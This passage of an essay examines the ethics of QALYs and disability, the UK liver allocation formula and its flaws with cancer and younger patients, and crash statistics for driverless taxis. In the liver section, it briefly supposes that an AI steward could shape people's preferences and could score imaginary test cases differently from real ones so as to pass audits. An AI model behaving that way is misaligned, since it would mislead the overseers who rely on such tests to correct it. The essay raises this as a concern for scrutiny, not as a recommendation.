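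Harris thinks that each life counts for one, and that a health service should save as many lives as it can rather than as many years. In one of his examples, seven people will die without treatment. Six would gain one year each, while George would gain seven years from an operation that costs five times as much as each of theirs. George's operation gains more years for the money, so ranking by QALYs would put him first, but Harris would save the six. His choice is attractive when the gains are one year and seven years, but much less so if the six would live for a month and George for forty years. Harris allows that a few extra hours or days may not be worth having, but thinks the patient should judge that.

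### Choosing without knowing who you are

Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson replied in 1995, first pointing out that QALYs often favour disabled people. Pomona College's *QALYs and the original position*, a set of notes for a philosophy class, covers their argument and Harris's answers. Pomona College's *QALY cases* (2015) gives their figures for two women who each have 40 years to live and could benefit from a $10,000 treatment. Karen is paraplegic, and treatment would raise her quality weight from 0.50 to 0.75, a gain of 10 QALYs. Lisa has a limp, and treatment would raise hers from 0.95 to 1, a gain of 2. Ranking by QALYs gives Karen priority because she would gain more.

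In September 2026 a study in *Value in Health* found no evidence that QALYs inherently disadvantage disabled people, according to ISPOR's *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* (2026). Cases like Karen's make that plausible for health care in general, but the finding wouldn't help a disabled patient competing for a heart.

Singer and colleagues conceded as much. Michelle and Nina have the same disabilities as Karen and Lisa, and both will die without a heart transplant. The transplant would give Michelle 40 × 0.50 = 20 QALYs and Nina 40 × 0.95 = 38, so Nina gets the heart. To defend this, they used the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and asked what people would choose if they didn't know which of the two they would be. They argued that self-interested people would want the heart to go to whoever had most to gain from it.

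Harris answered that everyone has an equal interest in going on living, and that nobody behind the veil could prefer saving one patient to saving the other. The Pomona notes support Singer's side with a calculation for another pair of patients with the same totals. Someone with an even chance of being either patient can expect 0.5 × 38 = 19 QALYs if the heart always goes to the patient with more QALYs, but only (0.25 × 20) + (0.25 × 38) = 14.5 if the hospital tosses a coin.

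The calculation is hard to fault if 0.50 is the right weight for Michelle's life. But if Michelle would put it at 0.90, she stands to gain 36 QALYs. The coin toss then has an expected value of 18.5 QALYs, compared with 19 for always choosing Nina. Half a QALY is a small loss, and many people would accept it to give both women a chance. The reply to Harris therefore depends on a weight that Michelle had no part in choosing. In *Double jeopardy*, McKie, Singer and Richardson use a starker case, a man who is confined to a wheelchair and often in severe back pain. His pain makes a low weight easier to accept, but most of the dispute is about disabilities that don't cause pain.

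Rawls himself thought people behind the veil would try to make the worst outcome as good as possible. According to the Pomona notes, such people would pay for kidney dialysis before hip replacements, because dying is worse than living with a bad hip. They would also have ranked treating appendicitis above capping teeth. The rule doesn't settle the choice between Michelle and Nina, since one of them dies whatever the hospital does.

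### Counting every added year equally

The *equal value of life years gained* (evLY) removes the deduction by crediting each year of added life equally, whatever the person's disability. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American organisation that assesses whether drugs are worth their price, introduced the measure in 2018. According to ICER's *Cost-Effectiveness, the QALY, and the evLY*, the organisation's reports give the evLY alongside the QALY.

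Healthcare Economist (2023) compares the two formulas. Both count improvements in quality of life the same way during the years a patient would have lived anyway. For the added years, the QALY multiplies by the patient's own quality weight, while the newer measure multiplies by the same value for every patient. In the ten-or-six case, the two patients therefore get equal scores under the newer measure.

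As a result, the measure doesn't reflect the quality of the added years. PIPC's *Equal Value of Life Years Gained (evLYG)* makes this criticism, and an invented example shows how this flaw could hurt a disabled patient. A woman with a quality weight of 0.6 will die in three years without treatment. Either of two drugs would let her live for 13 years, but only drug B would also relieve her symptoms. For simplicity, the example uses a common value of 1.

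| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Her quality weight on the drug | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| QALYs gained | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| Equal value of life years gained | 10.0 | 10.6 |

Drug B is better by 2.6 QALYs, but by only 0.6 on the newer measure, because relief counts only for the first three years. If drug B cost $130,000 more, the improvement would cost $50,000 per QALY but about $217,000 per equal-value year, and an insurer might well refuse to pay for it. Without drug B, the woman would live just as long but have ten years of symptoms she could have avoided.

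Beckstead and Ord, in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, argue that no rule can avoid this kind of problem. In their example, a clinic can treat only one of two young women. With treatment, Alice would live for 45 years but be blind. Beth could have either of two treatments, one giving her 60 years of life with blindness and the other 35 years in full health. After careful thought, she strongly prefers the 35 years.

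If both women would be blind, giving Beth 60 years seems better than giving Alice 45. Between Beth's own treatments, the one that gives her 35 healthy years is better because she prefers it. And Alice's 45 years should take priority over Beth's 35, unless Alice's blindness counts against her. Each judgment is reasonable, but together they form a circle in which every option is worse than another. To break it, the clinic must prefer a smaller benefit to a larger one, override Beth's choice for no one's gain, or discriminate against the blind. Using QALYs discriminates against the blind, while using equal-value years would give Beth the 60 years of blindness she doesn't want.

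One could also accept the circle. The clinic could award treatment to whoever stands to gain the most years, and then let her choose which treatment to take. Beth wins because of her 60-year option and chooses the 35 years. Beckstead and Ord object that if the vial for the 60-year treatment then fell off the table and broke, the doctor would have to treat Alice instead, even though nobody was going to use that vial. This is strange, but it is less obvious whether it is worse than systematically passing over blind people. They expect that most people will accept one or the other. They favour keeping QALYs because of how much health the approach has gained.

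### Whose judgment sets the weight

Most official quality weights come from the general public, most of whom don't have the condition they are judging. *It’s hard to say anything definitive about what severity really is* summarises the usual defence, which is that the public should decide what different states of health are worth because it pays for health care. Paying gives people a claim to decide how much to spend, but it doesn't mean they know what it is like to be blind.

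The public's judgment matters most for states that it considers worse than death. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, points out that keeping someone alive in such a state counts as a loss in QALYs. If the weight is −0.2, keeping a person alive for ten years scores −2 QALYs, so the population's health would appear to improve if doctors let the person die, even if the treatment were free. Schneider adds that the patients themselves usually consider their lives well worth living.

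Many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life, while outsiders assume they must be miserable. Researchers call this gap the disability paradox, and Oregon's survey had found a version of it. Outsiders may imagine the shock of becoming disabled and forget the years that follow, in which people learn new ways of doing things and find other things to care about. This adaptation makes their lives better, so a weight that leaves it out no longer reflects their quality of life.

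Using disabled people's own ratings of their quality of life would protect them when they compete for a donor heart, but it would also make curing their disability look less worthwhile, as the lower disability weight did for blindness.

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have both warned of a more troubling kind of adaptation, in which people who have been poor, ill or subordinate all their lives may stop wanting what they can't have. A woman who has never been allowed to study or earn money may say she is content, and mean it. A government that relied on her answer would conclude she needed nothing. A wheelchair user who has built a life she enjoys could give the same answer, so one can't tell them apart by their ratings alone. One would have to ask what each woman could have chosen instead, and whether she knew about it.

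### When the loss is independence

Oregon's commissioners valued independence in the sense of managing without help. Disability campaigners often use the word to mean control over one's own life, including the help one gets. A man who needs help dressing, but who hires his helper and decides when to get up, is independent in this second sense. A healthy man who dresses himself might have no such independence under an AI steward that made every important decision, yet he would score higher than the first man on a standard health questionnaire.

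Even if the questionnaire covered control, evaluators would still have to choose whose judgment to use, such as people's before the handover or after it. Suppose a steward's medicine raises everyone's quality weight by 0.1. Before the handover, people estimate that losing their say would lower it by 0.4. Ten years later, the same people put the loss at 0.05. Everyone is worse off by 0.3 using the first estimate, but better off by 0.05 using the second.

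The early judges might be wrong in the way outsiders are wrong about blindness, because they would be imagining the loss on its first day and might not see how much of their lives would carry on as before. They could also underestimate the loss, since people who have always had a say may not notice how much depends on it. The later judges would know what life under the steward was like, but they might have stopped wanting what they could no longer get. Unlike a spinal injury, the steward could also have influenced what they wanted over ten years.

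Sen worried that people who adapt to hardship may stop reporting it. This is one reason to prefer death rates to people's own reports, since adaptation does not hide deaths. But death rates will not reveal a loss of independence if the steward keeps people healthy.

People who had lived both ways and could still go back would be the best judges. Some people who become disabled as adults can at least compare the two lives, and a few later recover and can compare them again. After a handover, only people old enough to remember the time before could compare the two, and within about a century they would all have died.

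## The British liver score: an algorithm that allots years of life

The arguments about Michelle and Nina, and Alice and Beth, assume that the doctor knows how long each patient will live, but transplant services have to predict it. Since March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in Britain, has used a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score to rank adults waiting for a liver by how much a transplant is expected to extend their lives. In the scheme's official evaluation, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues say they believe the score is the first of its kind.

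The score is a few regression equations, very unlike a modern AI system, but it already does a job that people might give an AI steward. It decides which of several very ill people gets the next liver. British Liver Trust's *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants* (2026) puts the waiting list at 584 adults in March 2025.

### Two predictions and a subtraction

Before 2018, a donated liver usually went to the transplant centre for the donor's area, where doctors chose a patient mainly by need. The new scheme ranks patients nationally. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* states that the scheme aims to gain more years of life from the available livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

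For each patient, a computer predicts survival with the particular liver on offer and survival without any transplant. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, count 28 inputs, seven about the donor and 21 about the patient. The patient's age, blood tests and any liver cancer are among them. The score is then a subtraction:

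score = years expected with this liver − years expected without a transplant

Both terms count only the next five years. Suppose that without a transplant, a patient's chance of being alive falls steadily from 100 per cent today to 40 per cent in five years. The average over the period is 70 per cent, so the patient can expect to live 3.5 of the five years. If a transplant raises the chance of surviving five years to 85 per cent, the average becomes 92.5 per cent, or about 4.6 years. The score is the difference, 1.1 years.

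The survival curves come from the records of earlier patients. Statisticians start with a baseline curve and adjust it for each patient's risks. If 80 per cent of patients at baseline risk survive a year, a patient whose results double the risk of death at every moment of that year has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or 64 per cent, chance of surviving it.

Not every liver goes to the patient with the highest score. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, a 2026 paper, sets out the order in which patients are offered livers from donors who have died by brain death. People who will die very soon without a transplant come first, followed by some smaller groups, such as patients with a rare childhood liver cancer. The computer then draws lots to allocate the remaining livers. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, about 90 per cent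 of these go to patients ranked by score. The other 10 per cent go to people with "variant syndromes", conditions such as unbearable itching that can ruin a patient's life but are not immediately life-threatening.

A hospital can decline a liver for its patient, and the offer then passes to the next person. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to transplant centres, where doctors still choose who gets them.

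### What a five-year limit leaves out

A hypothetical 30-year-old would live for 4 years without a transplant and 40 with one, and a hypothetical 60-year-old would live for 1 year without and 12 with. A transplant would therefore add 36 years for the 30-year-old and 11 for the 60-year-old. But the formula only includes survival up to five years, so the calculated gain is 5 − 4 = 1 year for the 30-year-old and 5 − 1 = 4 years for the 60-year-old, who gets the liver.

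A somewhat longer limit would not change the order.

| Years counted | Gain credited to the 30-year-old | Gain credited to the 60-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 15 | 11 | 11 |
| 20 | 16 | 11 |
| No limit | 36 | 11 |

If both patients would outlive the limit with a new liver, they get the same credit for life after the transplant, so their scores differ only by how long each would live without one. Doubling the limit to ten years therefore leaves the 60-year-old exactly three years ahead. The 30-year-old scores higher only when the forecast covers more than fifteen years.

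In a 2024 essay, *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out that about 85 per cent of recipients survive five years, so most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant. Predicted survival with a transplant therefore hardly differs between groups, and the score mostly measures how soon patients would die without one. Yet the score replaced the old system in order to take account of survival after the operation. The developers chose a five-year period because they had no data for longer ones.

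There is still a decent argument for treating the 60-year-old first. Without a transplant, that patient will die in a year, while the 30-year-old can wait three years and still have one. If livers keep arriving, both can live, and the total gain may be larger than if the 30-year-old had gone first. The argument depends on the younger patient getting a liver in time. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* explains that hospitals have to send in new test results regularly. In principle, a patient who gets worse should therefore move up in time.

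### Fewer deaths in the first year

Before using the idea, the developers tested it in a simulation, which Allen and colleagues describe, on patients whose records were not used to build the equations. The simulation compared allocation by need, by survival after transplant and by the difference between the two. Allocation by the difference resulted in the fewest deaths and the most years of life.

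After the launch, deaths on the list fell significantly, and survival after transplants did not get worse. The table uses data from NHS Blood and Transplant's review to make a longer comparison, following adults who joined the non-emergency list in each year beginning 20 March. "Too ill" refers to patients whom doctors removed because their condition had deteriorated, including some who moved to the emergency list.

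| Joined the list | Transplant within a year | Still waiting after a year | Died or too ill within a year | Died or too ill within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 19% | 11% | 14% |
| 2015/16 | 67% | 18% | 10% | 12% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 14% | 11% | – |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 16% | 6% | 9% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 19% | 8% | 9% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
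| 2022/23 | 60% | 25% | 9% | 12% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 26% | 8% | 13% (first six months only) |

The scheme's first year looks very good. At the old rate, about 107 of the 986 people who joined the list in 2018/19 would have died or become too ill within a year, and only 64 did. The pandemic then caused widespread disruption. By 2023/24 the one-year figure was still better than before the scheme, but the latest two-year figures are nearly back to their level before it. More people now spend over a year on the list, so some of the deaths that used to come in the first year may now come in the second. As with the one-year survival rule in Newark, the result depends on how long patients are followed.

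These later figures may understate the score's benefit, though. Since 2020 only about 60 per cent of patients have had a transplant within a year, and fewer transplants should mean more deaths. The death rate has not risen above its old level, which suggests that the scheme is still directing livers to people who need them urgently.

It is harder to say how much of this improvement is due to the formula. Britain began sharing livers nationally at the same time, which alone would have helped very ill patients in areas with few donors. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing and a better measure of need together explain the improvement. The simulation is some evidence that the full formula adds something, but no region kept the old rules, so there is no comparison group.

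### Cancer that seemed to prolong life

Deaths fell overall, but in the first three years, excluding the pandemic suspension, patients with liver cancer rarely received a liver through the score. Attia and colleagues report that these patients were 58 per cent more likely than those with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they died or deteriorated.

To find out why, they invented patients with chronic liver disease and ran each through the formula twice, first without cancer and then with it, keeping everything else unchanged. Adding cancer lengthened a patient's predicted survival without a transplant, when it should have shortened it. On a scale where 1 means no effect, a small tumour scored 2.08 and a large one 1.49. Because the formula subtracts survival without a transplant, a patient who developed cancer became less likely to get an offer.

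The absurd result probably arose because the developers had fitted one set of equations to patients with cancer and another to patients without it, using different sources of data. Those with cancer may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each set of equations could look sensible alone, and the problem appeared only when somebody applied both to the same patient.

The scheme's own monitors had earlier raised concerns about how few offers cancer patients were getting, according to a 2020 paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, which adds that the equations dated from 2014. The first attempt to update them gave "unexpected results", so the statisticians changed the year of registration they used as a baseline, according to the organisation's 2021 paper. The new estimates took effect on 4 October 2022, four and a half years after the launch and five months before the critics published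 in the Lancet. In May 2023 officials made another correction, setting the effect of being in hospital to zero in the equations for patients without cancer.

Four transplant specialists defended the score in the same journal that July, in the letter *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). According to a reader's comment under the Narayanan essay, they argued that young people with cancer often have more stable livers, that their cancer can return after an early transplant, and that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. The medical point might justify making some cancer patients wait, but it doesn't justify predicting that an otherwise identical patient would live longer with a tumour.

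### The younger patients

Narayanan and colleagues quote a patient group's official submission from 2015, three years before the scheme began. The group warned that the five-year limit would understate what young people stood to gain. It added that the formula gave no weight to the extra years lost when a young person dies, or to what a long wait does to a career or a family.

In 2023 the BBC obtained figures on waiting times. Before the change, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. The gap had since grown to 156 days, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* (2023). An ageing waiting list probably doesn't explain this, since the median age of adults joining the list has stayed between 54 and 56. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that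 NHS Blood and Transplant answered that difficult decisions have to be made and the system was saving lives, and that 69 people had died waiting in the previous year.

A 2024 modelling study found that the formula predicted more benefit for older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the list than for many younger patients with severe, urgent disease. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, quotes this as the study's main finding. So the 30-year-old in the example might grow much sicker and still not reach the top. The finding weakens the defence that longer waits for younger patients need not be unfair because they can safely wait. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that for patients under 45, "no matter how ill, it is impossible for you to score high enough".

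Some younger patients do get livers by other routes. PSC Support is a charity for people with a bile-duct disease that often appears before the age of 40. In *NLOS*, its reply to a later official review, the charity calls the livers that hospitals allocate themselves a lifeline for some of its members. Doctors have used that freedom to help patients whom the score disadvantages, which they could not have done if the formula had controlled every liver.

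Deaths on the list can also fall while the years of life lost increase. Suppose that under an old system 100 people die waiting, 20 of them like the 30-year-old above and 80 like the 60-year-old. They lose (20 × 36) + (80 × 11) = 1,600 years. Under a new system only 80 die, 40 of each, and they lose (40 × 36) + (40 × 11) = 1,880 years. Deaths fall by a fifth, but the years lost rise by more than a sixth. These numbers are invented, and the real change was better in one respect, because older patients had previously been at greater risk and death rates on the list became more equal across the ages.

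The scheme's stated aim was more years of life, and a formula that ignores everything after the fifth year serves that aim poorly. Someone who agrees with John Harris that each life counts for one may still think the score is about right.

Neither death rates nor the score reflects what waiting is like. The score has no quality weight, so it avoids the deduction that disabled people object to in QALYs, but it also leaves out suffering that doesn't kill. One patient in the joint response, aged 27 at transplant, had secretly planned suicide after two years on the list. Another, whose itching made sleep almost impossible, waited two years as a variant-syndrome patient. The statistics would count both as survivors after a successful transplant.

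### Finding the fault from outside

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, learned by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. Narayanan and colleagues retell her story from a November 2023 Financial Times investigation. Her liver doctors knew little about the formula, and when she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. No doctor could override the score, and there was no way to appeal.

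Meredith then found a website where anybody could enter a patient's details and see the resulting score. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who co-wrote the Lancet letter on cancer, had built it with his team. She didn't need to follow the equations, because she could change the age and see how the score changed.

Harrison's team needed the formula to build such a tool and to run their simulated patients. Showing that real people had suffered required waiting times by age and outcomes by disease, which the overall death rate could not provide. Publishing the 28 inputs was much less useful. Narayanan and colleagues observe that official communications discussed the inputs at length, although the problem with age came mainly from the output, five-year survival, which was used as a proxy for lifespan.

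Even with all this, and a written warning in 2015, the effect on younger patients became widely known only in the scheme's sixth year. The people running it were public servants who published regular reports and, by their critics' account, were doing their best to save lives. Critics of an AI steward could try the same test, changing one fact about an imaginary patient. But the liver formula scores imaginary patients exactly as it scores real ones, while a system clever enough to tell them apart might score them differently.

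### The redesign

NHS Blood and Transplant opened a review of the scheme to patients in March 2025, as British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) announced, and presented draft recommendations that September. PSC Support's reply to the draft describes the main ones:

- a score based on need, with measures of quality of life as well as the risk of death
- no use of age as an unadjusted factor
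- extra points for patients with conditions that the score underrates
- a public tool for calculating scores
- an appeals process, to begin immediately

Ranking by need openly gives up the prediction of years gained, which the five-year limit had already made nearly irrelevant. It won't automatically help younger patients, because the 60-year-old in the example, with one year left, still needs the liver sooner than the 30-year-old with four. Whether younger patients do better will depend on the adjustments for age and quality of life, and PSC Support accepts the review's view that good tools for measuring quality of life don't yet exist.

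The charity was also alarmed that changes officials had agreed to make had not been implemented after more than five years, and it asked for computer systems that could keep up with such changes. The review was complete by the end of 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reports that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe would lead the work to implement it. Rowe was one of five researchers who had shown in the Lancet that the formula treated cancer as good for survival.

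## Driverless cars: handing over control on the evidence of crashes

Driverless taxis share the streets with human drivers, so researchers have a comparison group, which they lacked for the liver formula. Mills reports that supporters of handing control to AI also cite driverless cars, arguing that once these cars have better statistics than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive far less, if at all. If that is right, the same reasoning might apply to anything an AI does better than people, including running a country.

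According to Castro, Amodei distinguishes letting an AI complete a task from letting it govern society. In a driverless taxi, the passenger chooses the destination, and the software only has to get there safely. A government also has to set goals, for instance when it decides whether to spend money on hospitals or schools. A low crash rate is good evidence of driving skill, but it has little bearing on who should make such choices.

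Even for cars, the statistics alone don't justify "if at all". Someone can sensibly prefer the safer taxi without wanting to ban other people from driving. A ban might still be justified, since bad drivers kill people who never agreed to the risk, but people who like driving would lose something that crash rates don't measure.

### 271 million miles

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its driverless taxis had travelled 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares the taxis' crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance. The last two columns are calculated from the published reductions.

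| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Expected of human drivers | Waymo's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 1,024 | 183 |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 437 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 58 | 3 |

Three serious crashes is a small number, so the total could partly reflect luck. If the taxis' true average were more than nine such crashes over this distance, a total of three or fewer would be very unlikely, so the real reduction is probably at least 85 per cent.

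Crash rates for human drivers take more work to calculate than those for the taxis. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties, then keep only the data for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A taxi that crashes after 100 miles has the same rate as each of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if its rate were compared with one crash per 200 miles.

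The researchers also give more weight to the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most, because crash rates vary widely by location. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Finally, they divide the recorded injury rate by 0.68, because American police never hear about an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and the taxis' advantage would shrink from 82 per cent to 74 per cent.

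Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) suggests that the cars are likely even safer than these figures show, because many human drivers' crashes go unreported. That may be true for the airbag and serious-injury figures, which Waymo doesn't correct for underreporting, but the injury benchmark already includes that correction.

The average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. Suppose such people drive 5 per cent of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as everyone else. Everyone else would then crash about 31 per cent less often than the average, and the taxis would still have roughly three-quarters fewer injury crashes than them. These proportions are invented, and Waymo says nobody has good data on how many miles impaired people drive, but they would have to be much more extreme for unimpaired drivers to match the taxis.

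### What outsiders found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, checked the record by a different method. Its researchers read the crash reports that companies filed between 2021 and 2024 with the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and judged whether an ordinary driver would have reported each crash to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the share that would have been reported at only 22 per cent of 736 crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's taxis had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

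The injury result is almost the same as Waymo's own. Results for all reportable crashes varied more, from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute still had to rely on Waymo for the crash reports and the mileage.

Insurance claims come from the people on the other side of a crash, who have good reason to report it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury than the general driving population. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features. The insurer Swiss Re led the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

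The advantage has also lasted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80 per cent reduction in injury crashes at 7.1 million miles, close to the figure at 271 million. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates still call Waymo's data incomplete. They have a point, but it probably doesn't reverse the result.

One gap in Waymo's comparison is that it leaves out crashes a taxi causes without being hit, because it covers only crashes on ordinary streets in which something touches the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes one such omitted crash, based on Waymo's own report to regulators. On a rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles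 got round it. A fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

The rule about contact is fair in one sense, since police records also omit human drivers who cause a crash without making contact. But it favours a driver whose typical mistake is to stop in the wrong place, which seems to describe Waymo. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Other drivers clearly made most of the serious mistakes, and where the Waymo might have contributed, it was nearly always by being too cautious.

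Safer taxis could also lead to more driving. Waymo answers that total mileage would have to rise by over 80 per cent before crashes increased. That figure is too low where taxis replace cars, because at 18 per cent of the human crash rate, taxis could drive more than five miles for each mile people stop driving before crashes increased. But a taxi ride that replaces a bus journey, or an empty taxi on its way to a customer, may add crashes without removing any.

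### Why 275 million miles

At least three people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos. The first death was in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the other cars, Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area. That September, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist died after he ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park and was thrown in front of another car. The law firm Reyes Law reviewed the federal crash file and found no other death reported between June 2025 and July 2026.

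In August 2026 an SUV in Dallas struck a man crossing the road and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of a Waymo taxi. The taxi had detected him stepping out and had already slowed from 24 mph to about 5. Police said nobody was at fault (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*).

The software doesn't seem to have caused any of these deaths. They still have to be counted, because the figures for human drivers include every death, regardless of who was to blame. Deaths are also so rare per mile that even 271 million miles of driving are not enough to show whether the cars prevent them.

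Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far a driverless fleet would have to go. American drivers were then killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same death rate, *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is:

(1 − *r*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*rn*)

The chance shrinks as the miles add up. It reaches 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3, and 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 is roughly 275 million miles, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from the study. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers, or more so, would get that far without a death at most one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet which manages it is no worse than human drivers. (This does not mean a 95 per cent chance that it is no worse, which would also depend on what else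 we know about the cars.)

In 2016 the required distance seemed out of reach. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed twelve and a half years to cover it, and no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. By late 2025 Waymo was driving almost 15 million miles a month, and its fleet has now covered about the distance the calculation requires. But there has been at least one death along the way, and each death increases the distance required.

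| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths in 271 million miles, and Waymo's taxis are known to have had two. A fleet just as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer deaths 43 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough, since the national rate includes freeways and country roads, and counts each death once however many vehicles were involved. The national rate has also varied between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At a rate of 1.34, a fleet would need only 224 million miles without a death to show that it is safer than human drivers. Driverless Future, a commentator's site, puts the requirement at 291 million miles because it counts fatal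 crashes instead of deaths.

Showing that a fleet is somewhat safer than human drivers takes much longer than showing it is no worse. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for showing a 20 per cent improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer fleet about 44. A total of 44 could easily vary by six or seven either way by chance, so a gap of 11 is only just convincing. Showing that a fleet is much safer would take fewer miles.

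Waymo says it has driven too few miles to report deaths separately, so injuries serve as a proxy. On these figures, human drivers have injury crashes roughly 350 times as often as they kill someone. Injury crashes are therefore common enough to show clearly that the taxis hurt fewer people, with 183 crashes against 1,024 for human drivers.

The substitution works if deaths fall along with injuries, and there is some reason to expect that they will. Speeding, drink, distraction and unfastened seat belts are leading causes of fatal crashes, and the software doesn't speed, drink or get distracted. In simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's researchers found that their software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo was testing its own product, but simulations like these are the right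 kind of evidence to consider alongside the mileage. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that miles driven should add to the confidence engineers had before the car went on the road, rather than be treated as the only evidence about it.

If a rare failure affected every car at once, past injuries would no longer be a reliable guide to deaths. In April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Apollo Go appeared to shut down all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. The calculation treats each mile as a separate trial with the same risk, but cars running the same program can all fail together, as human drivers do not. A fleet can drive millions of miles safely and then have many crashes in one afternoon. A software update can also change the risk overnight, and Waymo's totals combine miles driven by many versions.

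### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors failed to detect that she was underneath, so it pulled over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

Cruise's written report to NHTSA the next day left out the dragging, although the form asked for details of what happened after the crash. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, employees had tried to show regulators a video that morning, but the part with the dragging did not play, and nobody mentioned it. They handed over a copy of the video the same day, but Cruise did not correct the report, and a further report ten days after the crash also omitted the dragging. The company later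 admitted to filing a false record and paid a $500,000 fine.

Omitting the dragging would not have changed the number of injury crashes, because Cruise had reported a crash with an injured pedestrian, which counts once either way. But the dragging mattered most for judging the software, since a human driver had caused the first collision. An operator can therefore report every crash and still hide what its cars do wrong.

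Regulators found out because the video existed and they had the power to demand it. California revoked Cruise's permit, the company stopped all its operations, and the state later fined it another $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. IIHS counts this as one of two crashes that were enough to end a driverless programme. In the other, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

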